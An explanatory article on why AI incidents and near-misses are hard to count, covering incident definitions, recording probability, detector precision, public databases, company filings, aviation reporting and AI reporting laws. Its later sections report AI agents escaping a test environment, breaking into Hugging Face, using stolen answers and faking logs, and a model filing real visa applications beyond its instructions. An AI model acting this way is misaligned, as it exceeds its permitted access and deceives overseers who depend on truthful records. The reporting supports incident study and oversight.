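# Detecting AI incidents and near-misses from incomplete and noisy records

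## What are AI incidents and near-misses, and why is counting them hard?

An AI incident, in the narrow sense, is an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm, such as an injury or a financial loss. A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Regulators, researchers and AI developers collect records of such events to learn how systems fail and whether they are failing more often. The records come from news coverage, voluntary reports, legally required reports, public posts and developers' own logs, but most minor failures appear in none of these sources.

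Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language-model program that edits files and runs commands by itself, to tidy up a project folder. The agent deletes a file that the programmer still needs. The programmer notices within minutes, restores the file from last night's backup and retypes a few lines. No journalist hears of it, and no law requires anyone to report it. The agent's developer may have a log of the delete command, but it sits among many delete commands that users wanted. Larger mistakes of the same kind do become public. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Nobody knows how many small deletions there are for each large one.

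### Three definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. In a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, propose a working definition of an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

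- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines a hazard in the same words as an incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Perset and Aranda expressly put near-misses under hazards, so the category includes both a car that swerved just in time and a flaw in the car's design. One can ask how many swerves there were last year because each has a date, but a design flaw has no date and may cause no swerves or thousands.

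The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, defines incidents differently. Its current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. The rules say "alleged" because the editors record what public documents claim and do not rule on whether each claim is true. To decide whether a system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it.

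An event counts as "near harm" only if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system broke the chain. For example, it is near harm if a bank employee stops a customer who is about to send money to a voice-cloning scammer, but usually not if a built-in safeguard works as designed. Risks without any event go into a separate class called "issues", which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced after a backlog of reports that did not fit the definition of an incident. One of its examples is the finding that slight changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

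Wei and Heim use the widest definition of an incident, which covers both harm events and near-misses, regardless of what prevented the harm. They use "hazard" for a condition of the system itself, so a near-miss that the OECD calls a hazard is not a hazard under their definition. They note that the field had no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and they do not claim that theirs is ready for practical use.

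The table below shows how differently the three schemes classify cases involving a factory robot. The two middle rows are examples from the database's guide, and the other classifications come from applying each scheme's definition to the case.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot injures a worker | Incident | Incident | Incident (harm event) |
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident (near-miss) |
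| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not an incident | Hazard | Incident (near-miss) |
| Researchers show that such robots could fail, but none has | Issue | Hazard | Issue |

The deleted file is hard to classify under all three. A few lost minutes probably count as what Atherton and McGregor call "ordinary friction", which their database leaves out. The case is arguably a near harm, because the programmer's own backup was an outside factor that prevented a real loss. That argument would fail if the agent had restored the file from a copy it makes automatically, even though the programmer would have lost the same few minutes. Either way, the database would exclude the case, because it requires a public document and there isn't one.

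These choices can change a total several times over. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Counting only the incidents that caused harm would have cut the total to about a fifth. It is not known whether AI failures divide in similar proportions, and the existing records are poor evidence. An early classification of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database put 41 under "harm caused", 15 under "near miss" and 44 under "unclear/unknown".

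From here on, "incident" means an event with actual harm, except where a source counts near-misses too.

### Why a count of records is not a count of harms

Even with a fixed definition, a rising number of records can have several causes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts run together the scale of use, the frequency of harm per use and the tendency of people to notice and report it. These three factors multiply:

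$$\text{expected recorded count} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{recording probability}$$

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as conversations with a chatbot or miles driven by a car. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The recording probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in a given record. The expected count is an average, so the actual count in any single year will be somewhat higher or lower by chance.

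Some invented figures show what the formula implies.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | × 4 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × ½ |
| Harms | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Recording probability | 2% | 5% | × 2.5 |
| Expected records | 2 | 10 | × 5 |

If records rise fivefold while harms double and the harm rate halves, three observers could correctly describe three different trends. A newspaper that looked only at the database would report a surge in records. A health service that treats the injured would see twice as many patients, and a person deciding whether to use the system would face half the earlier risk.

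We cannot tell from the two record counts alone which explanation is true. Suppose that exposure had stayed at 1 million uses and the recording probability at 2%, while the harm rate rose to 1 in 2,000. Year 2 would then have 500 harms and, again, 10 expected records. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) likewise argues that a doubling of reported harms would look the same in the data whether it came from more failures, better reporting, better detection or wider deployment.

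Exposure is in principle the easiest factor to measure, and for self-driving cars, regulators can obtain both crash counts and miles driven. Santoro finds exposure hard to measure in nearly every other area. He cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI influences, which is the number needed to calculate a harm rate.

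Sometimes it is unclear what to count. In a hospital, the unit could be each model output, each clinical decision that a model informed, or each patient encounter in which a model was active. If ten harms occur across 1,000 encounters, with 200 model outputs per encounter, the harm rate is 1 in 100 encounters or 1 in 20,000 outputs. Both figures are correct, so two hospitals' rates can be compared only if both use the same unit.

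The recording probability is even harder to estimate, because doing so requires knowing something about the events that went unrecorded. Other fields have managed it. For example, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. No general figure of this kind exists for AI, and a single figure would not be enough because the probability differs between kinds of event. Mengesha and colleagues describe news-based databases as biased towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English and against slow, diffuse harms.

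This tilt distorts the apparent mix of failures as well as their number. If there were 10 serious harms, each with a 50% chance of being recorded, and 10,000 minor ones, each with a 0.05% chance, the record would hold five of each on average. A reader would conclude that half of all harms are serious, when the true share is about one in a thousand.

The probability that an event is recorded also depends on the rules for inclusion, which can change. Before November 2024, the OECD's news monitor defined its terms differently. In the OECD's *Event Registry data*, an incident or hazard was any event that "might or might not lead to harm", and an event that did lead to harm was an "accident". The OECD has since been relabelling older entries to match its present definitions. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a rule set that grows over time. A jump in either series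 may therefore result from an editorial decision about what to include.

The identity also assumes that one record stands for one harm, which databases do not guarantee. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated to represent 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Nearly all of that total must come from three composite entries, one of which relies on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. Three other entries described safety tests. Entries rose sixfold and estimated harms rose at least five-thousandfold, but neither ratio reliably measures how much more often chatbots failed.

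### Why searching for failures produces false alarms

When incident records are incomplete, developers and researchers can search for cases themselves. A developer can run a detector, often a language model, over conversation logs, and a researcher can do the same with news articles or public posts. Three quantities determine how useful the results are. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are true cases. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases.

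Suppose a detector scans 1 million conversations, of which 100 contain a real failure (a base rate of 0.01%). With a recall of 90%, it finds 90 of those failures. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, it raises 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged conversations contain a real failure, so precision is about 0.9%.

In general, with recall $r$, base rate $b$ and false-positive rate $f$,

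$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When failures are rare, $b$ is tiny and the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Better recall hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all 100 failures would have a precision of only 1%. For half of the flagged items to be real failures, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000.

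Such a detector is still useful because it reduces the number of conversations a reviewer must read to find one failure from about 10,000 to about 112. But at two minutes per item, reviewing everything it flagged would take one person more than eight working weeks, and publishing the number of flagged items as the number of failures would overstate the failures by a factor of about 100.

The same detector is far more precise on material that someone has already filtered. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keeps around 10 as incidents or hazards, though elsewhere the same page gives an average of 30 a day. These are the monitor's own classifications, so 1% only roughly approximates the true base rate. At a 1% base rate, the detector from the example would reach a precision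 of about 48%. Precision measured on news articles therefore doesn't show how precise a detector would be on raw chat logs.

### What the absence of a record means

A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged items. Recall is harder to estimate because the failures the detector missed are among the items nobody has read. To estimate it, the reviewer needs either a ground truth (an independent, more complete record to check against) or a careful reading of a random sample of the items the detector didn't flag. If 0.01% of conversations contain a failure, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one on average.

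Incident databases have the same gap on a larger scale, because they record some events as failures but do not mark the rest as safe. Statisticians call items "unlabelled" when nobody has marked whether they are cases. In year 1 of the earlier example, 2 of the 1 million uses had a record. The other 999,998 were unlabelled, and 98 of them had caused harm. An analyst who treated all the unlabelled uses as safe would put the harm rate at 2 per million when it was 100 per million. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm as one of the four basic problems with raw incident counts.

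How strongly an empty record suggests that no harm occurred depends on the recording probability. If $H$ harms occur and each has an independent chance $p$ of being recorded, the chance that none appears is $(1-p)^H$. With 100 harms and a recording probability of 2%, that chance is about 13%, so an empty record would not be very surprising. Wildlife strikes on aircraft have an estimated recording probability of 91%, so two strikes would both go unrecorded less than 1% of the time, and a year without reports would be good evidence that no strikes occurred. For files that coding agents delete and programmers quietly restore, the recording probability is presumably close to zero, so an empty list is compatible with no such deletions or with many thousands.

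## How do public databases find incidents, and what do they miss?

Most public records of AI incidents begin as news stories. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, where editors review articles that people submit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to group and classify news coverage. Both miss most harms and count some more than once.

### How a news story becomes an entry

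On 14 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a patient who had agreed to let an AI scribe, a program that transcribes medical appointments, listen to her first visit to a urologist. The scribe made up a claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms, and it went into her medical record. The AI Incident Database lists the story as incident 1695 and dates the listing 18 September, five weeks after publication.

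An entry in the database starts when somebody submits a document, usually a news article but sometimes an academic paper, a legal filing or a social media post. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit stories they happen to read. Some also run keyword searches and alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. By the time of their count, the database had received 5,866 submissions. Only 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, an average of 40 each. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people read.

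Editors then decide whether the submission meets the database's definition of an incident. If it does, they decide whether it describes a new event or belongs with an existing entry.

Databases can add incidents years after the press first reports them. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested for using a licence-plate reader system to track his estranged wife. A local television station had reported the arrest in October 2022. The incident count for a given year can therefore keep rising long after that year ends.

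The ABC's story could enter the OECD monitor without anyone submitting it. A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles that appear to cover the same AI-related event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it could have joined the two articles if another newspaper had picked up the scribe story on 16 August. But if a regulator had opened an investigation in September, the monitor might have counted the new articles as a second event.

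### How large the collections are

The automated route produces far more entries. Around May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used a snapshot of the database from 27 July 2026 that held 1,597 incidents. That is about twice the "over 750" that some of the database's editors reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

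The trade-press article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reported that the OECD's monitor added about 330 new incident reports a month in 2025, or about 11 a day. That is close to the lower of the two daily figures on the OECD's own page.

Paeth and colleagues list several other public trackers. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also covers AI incidents in general. Others, such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database and the Database of AI Litigation, cover narrower subjects. The AI Vulnerability Database collects weaknesses in AI systems rather than events.

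### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The AI scribe's error had to pass through all of them:

- Detection: the harm occurs and someone can notice it. The false claim stood in a record that a person could read.
- Attribution: someone recognises the harm as a failure of AI. Somebody had to realise that the scribe had made up the claim and that the doctor had not simply misheard.
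- Recording: a record of the harm exists and survives. The medical notes preserved the error.
- Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches someone who reports it. The patient's story reached a journalist.
- Capture: the database picks up the report. Someone submitted the ABC's article.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition. The editors accepted the case as an incident.

AI's role in an incident can take years to come to light. In October 2024, a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. The AI Incident Database listed the attack in September 2026, citing a Swiss news report on the indictment. According to the report, the attacker had used ChatGPT while planning it. Without that detail, the attack would have had no known connection to AI.

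The recording probability is the product of the chances of passing each filter:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

Each $p_i$ is the share of events reaching a filter that pass it. Suppose every filter lets through 60%, an invented figure. Then $0.6^6 \approx 0.047$, so about 4.7% of harms would reach the database. Of 1,000 harms, 600 would pass detection, 360 attribution, 216 recording, 130 disclosure, 78 capture and 47 scope.

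A database directly influences only capture and scope. If it picked up and accepted every published report, the total in this example would rise from 4.7% to 13% of harms. The other 87% never became public reports, although users may have described some of them in their own posts.

Differences between kinds of harm compound across filters. If one kind of harm had a 95% chance of passing each of six filters and another had a 30% chance, the database would contain about 74% of the first and 0.07% of the second, so a roughly threefold difference at each filter would become a roughly thousandfold difference overall.

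Mengesha and colleagues say a US chatbot's shocking output has a high chance of inclusion if it goes viral and the company issues a statement. They say the same of a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They put three kinds of incident in a middle group: algorithmic bias cases that go through the courts, incidents that academic surveys uncover, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

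One example of an incident with a low chance of being recorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalising people who live in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford a lawsuit, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Some harms are invisible to each person they affect. Paeth and colleagues discuss an entry about YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted that the election was legitimate. Detecting this pattern requires comparing recommendations across many users.

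Even if the law required incidents to be reported, databases would still miss some. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the company running a system may lack the facts, because its logs recorded too little or someone destroyed them.

### When one harm becomes several entries

The filters exclude some incidents, but other errors inflate the count. News about an incident often continues for months or years, as lawsuits and analyses follow the first reports. Because the OECD monitor uses a four-day window, it can record each wave of coverage as a new entry. It also counts composite stories as incidents, although these articles discuss a general pattern or several cases together rather than one particular event.

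Mengesha and colleagues repeated their search for chatbot self-harm cases in the monitor's US entries and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The three 2025 cases involved four harms.

The entries therefore rose almost tenfold while the identifiable harms rose from one to four. Some of the composite stories may well describe further real harms, but nobody could count those harms from the stories. The formula for the expected number of records needs a fourth factor to allow for this:

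$$\text{expected entries} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{recording probability} \times \text{entries per recorded harm}$$

In the chatbot example, the last factor was 8 in 2024 and about 19 in 2025, so an analyst who divided both years' entries by the same number would still have overstated the increase. Both ratios come from very small numbers on a single topic and do not apply to the monitor as a whole.

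In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor as they stood in early September 2026. They used language models to discard reports from the OECD monitor in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and to group records of the same event. They counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident.

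The combined list contains 9,001 incidents since 2016. The two human-edited collections supplied 2,872 and the monitor added 6,129. The monitor had already listed 9,218 incidents around May, so at least a third of its entries were removed. Some were not incidents, some duplicated each other and some matched an incident in the other two collections, so the share removed is not a duplication rate. The overlap between collections can help estimate how many incidents all of them miss.

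The fourth factor can also be far below one. The two chatbot entries that Mengesha and colleagues took to represent thousands of harms each are extreme cases, but other entries also cover more than one harm. One covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, while other Tesla crashes have their own entries. Paeth and colleagues explain that published reports often lack the details editors need to tell one crash from another.

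Some cases have no single correct number of entries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has one entry for the scandal, but Paeth and colleagues note that the harm to each family could also count as a separate incident. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, and the harm has no obvious end, since many children went into foster care as a result.

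Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. This is plausible for harms that are unlikely to be recorded, but less so for rare, dramatic ones. Journalists may report nearly all of those and return to each one several times, so the number of entries could exceed the number of harms.

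### Issues and variants

The AI Incident Database has two categories for material that does not fit into a list of separate events. "Issues" are the risks described earlier that have no associated event, and Paeth and colleagues plan to align them with the OECD's hazards. "Variants" repeat an incident already in the database, with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems.

The variant category is meant for failures of widely used products. A translation program can make the same offensive mistake for many people, and a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands even if it rarely invents facts. If editors recorded a coding agent's deletion of a programmer's file as an incident, they could attach later deletions by the same agent as variants instead of investigating and writing up each one from scratch. This keeps the list manageable, but ten thousand similar deletions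 could appear in it as one incident.

### Can software match reports to incidents?

To avoid duplicates, editors must recognise events they have already listed, and headlines are a poor guide. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, 54 workers received treatment according to one headline, and 24 went to hospital according to another. A reader who saw only the headlines could take them for two accidents.

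Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could find the right incident for each report. They used a copy of the AI Incident Database from October 2024, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. A language model converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a report with embedding $a$ and an incident with embedding $b$, the program calculated their cosine similarity:

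$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity score is higher when the two lists of numbers point in more similar directions. The program then ranked all incidents by their similarity to the report, so an editor could check the top few instead of searching the whole database.

Russo and colleagues trained the models on 75% of the data, used 12.5% to adjust them and tested them on the remaining 12.5% (475 reports). The table shows how often the right incident was among the first three suggestions.

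| Method | Right incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
| Keyword search with added machine-written queries | 70.4% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best embedding model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

The best model therefore failed to suggest the right incident for only about 9 of the 475 reports. In another experiment, Russo and colleagues sorted the training reports by date and added them in five batches. With only the first batch, the right incident was in the top three for 92.1% of the test reports. This fell to 88.3% after the third batch and reached 95.3% with all five.

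The test was easier than an editor's real task because every report in it belonged to an incident already in the database. The program returns a ranking even when the event is new, so it would need a similarity threshold below which it suggests a new entry. A threshold that is too low would merge separate events, and one that is too high would create duplicates. The 98.2% figure does not measure how often either error would happen. Russo and colleagues list testing the program in the editors' actual workflow as a next step.

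Comparing each new article with all past incidents might also rejoin some of the incidents that the OECD's four-day window splits. Russo and colleagues did not test the method on the monitor's data, which contains many composite stories that have no single right match.

### Do companies report the same incidents?

Companies often know about failures before journalists do, so their own reports could in principle cover incidents that the news misses. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose material risks, roughly those that a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Two studies from 2026 compared incidents in public databases with those filings. Both start from incidents already in a database, so they can measure what companies disclose but not what share of all incidents the databases record. Measuring that share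 would require checking the databases against an independent list of failures.

Chincholikar and Chawla began with the AI Incident Database's 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026. They matched 307 of them to 21 companies that file domestic reports with the SEC. Most of the others involved private companies, named no specific organisation or named one that the researchers could not identify with confidence. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307.

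For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and coded the most specific disclosure they found.

| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
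| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies disclosed 7 of the 307 incidents in any concrete way, or 2.3% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.6%). The general language matched the event in both technology and type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

The seven disclosures mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million from closing its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge for its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla found no concrete disclosure for any of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content or the 57 errors by generative AI.

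Their checks leave some room for error. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the legal category, so they give a range of 5 to 7 disclosed incidents. They also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents without a concrete disclosure and found nothing they had missed, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7.2%. At that rate, they would have missed about 22 disclosures across all 300 such incidents. The total would then be four times as high, but still under 10% of the incidents they studied.

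Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a company that doesn't disclose an incident hasn't necessarily broken the law. An incident can be embarrassing or harmful without being important to investors, and US law imposed no general duty to report AI incidents during the period they studied.

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether a company's filings mentioned the type of risk behind an incident, even if they never mentioned the incident itself. They used the 1,901 of their 9,001 merged incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after the event. They used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 risk types. The main model's labels closely matched a human coder's in checks on 100 incidents and 100 passages.

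For 950 incidents, or half, the company disclosed the risk type neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. For 845, it disclosed the risk type both times. It added the risk type only after the incident in 99 cases and dropped it in 7. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk when somebody can make them pay for it.

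The share of incidents with a risk type not disclosed in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the filings contain little more about actual events. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its risk description to mention the specific technology, product or harm.

The two studies' headline figures, 97.7% without a concrete disclosure and 50% without the risk type, differ because they measure different things. Both studies also measured how often companies disclosed the incident itself, and the results are close. Chincholikar and Chawla found disclosure in 1.3% of cases, and Allmendinger and colleagues found it in 1.7%. These results don't independently confirm each other, because both samples include incidents from the AI Incident Database and the same few technology companies dominate both.

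Most recorded incidents fall outside this source because 6,771 of the 9,001 involve no company registered with the SEC. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but their sample excludes OpenAI because it is private.

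## Do reporting systems bring near-misses to light?

News coverage and company filings rarely mention an event that harmed nobody. The people involved know what happened, but they could lose their licence or job, or be sued, for reporting it. US aviation has collected reports of such events for fifty years by protecting the people who submit them. Current laws on AI developers mostly require a report only after serious harm, so they exclude nearly all near-misses.

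### How aviation gets people to report close calls

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call, which the airline discussed only within the company. Two months later, TWA flight 514 crashed. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the United event had foreshadowed the accident. In April 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to collect such warnings from the whole industry.

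Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high. No other aircraft is nearby, and nobody is hurt. The system then works as follows:

1. The pilot describes the event on a form, online or on paper. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can also send reports.
2. The form goes to NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. The FAA funds the system, but NASA pays for its director, an arrangement that NASA (2017) credits with assuring independence and confidentiality.
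3. The FAA waives the penalty. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years, and the report went off within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.
4. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event into one record and may phone the pilot for details.
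5. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, removes all identifying details from the record and destroys the original.
6. If the report describes a continuing danger, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it. Selected reports also enter a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints the lessons.

The returned strip lets the pilot prove to the FAA that the report exists, while NASA keeps no name that anyone could demand.

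NASA has no authority to correct the problems reported to it, but it can issue alerts about them. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. By the end of 2023, NASA had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, some airlines run their own programmes on the same principles, so the method does not depend on a national agency.

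### Why the reports do not measure danger

Reports to ASRS rose from about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching 22-fold rise in the danger of flying. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Most of that fall probably reflects fewer flights.

NASA says that ASRS is a system for detecting safety issues, including "weak" signals, and for generating hypotheses, and that it is not a "Big Data" system. ASRS's standard caution to database users is that reporting is voluntary, so the reports are not a random sample and cannot show how common a problem is. At best, the number of separate events in the database is a lower bound on the number that occurred. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people have nevertheless often treated the data as statistically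 valid.

The immunity probably distorts the mix of reports. A pilot who may have broken a rule has a stronger reason to file within 10 days than one who watched another aircraft stray. So a hundred reports of wrong altitudes and ten of faulty runway lights do not show that the first problem is ten times as common, but an investigator can use both as leads.

### What the law requires of AI developers

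The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will have little to apply to before those dates.

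California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. The RAISE Act's duties cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
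|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Near-misses | No | No | Only some cases of deception by a model | As in California |
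| Training and internal use | Unclear | Mostly no | Yes, if a trigger applies, but not all evaluations | As in California |
| Start | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" resembles the OECD's definition of an incident, but three of the four kinds of harm count only if they are serious. A near-miss cannot qualify because the event must have led to harm, directly or indirectly.

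The American reporting trigger is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois (whose SB 315 also starts in 2027) define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

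The fourth category does not require harm, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

California also collects some information about models that the public cannot use. According to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), developers must periodically submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries cover possible future events, so they don't replace a list of incidents and near-misses that have already happened.

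### What a severity threshold removes

None of these duties would normally cover a coding agent that deletes a file which the programmer then restores, even if it happened a million times. For events below the threshold, the recording probability is zero by design. If every developer complied perfectly, the expected number of reports would be

$$\text{expected reports} = N \times S(t)$$

where $N$ is the number of events and $S(t)$ is the share of them at or above the severity threshold $t$. If 10,000 AI failures divided by severity like the hospital incidents that Wei and Heim cite, a duty to report only major harm would produce fewer than 100 reports.

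A harm threshold also makes the record depend on luck. Two hospitals could have the same software failure, and only the one whose staff noticed too late would have anything to report. An analyst estimating how often the software fails would count one failure instead of two.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, said at a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

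Arnold and Llerena had already explained why the law might not apply. The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, which ruled out the first three categories. Under the fourth category, the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers to complete its test, though it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this. The exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The condition of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because one break-in with limited damage is far from mass casualties.

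Mission Local later reported an independent finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the evidence of deception but does little to show that the condition on catastrophic risk was met. Mission Local also describes the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude more incidents than the wording Arnold and Llerena quote.

Cal OES defended the outcome by saying that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but it means the state's own records could omit a breach serious enough to prompt an investigation by its attorney general. The breach was also an actual incident rather than a near-miss, because the agents entered another company's systems.

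The public learned of the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the fourth category is circular, because the law makes the report depend on facts that the report should help to establish. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether catastrophic risk has increased, without investigating first.

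### A federal definition that includes near-misses

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 and that caused no apparent harm. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file incomplete visa applications, 20 in all, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

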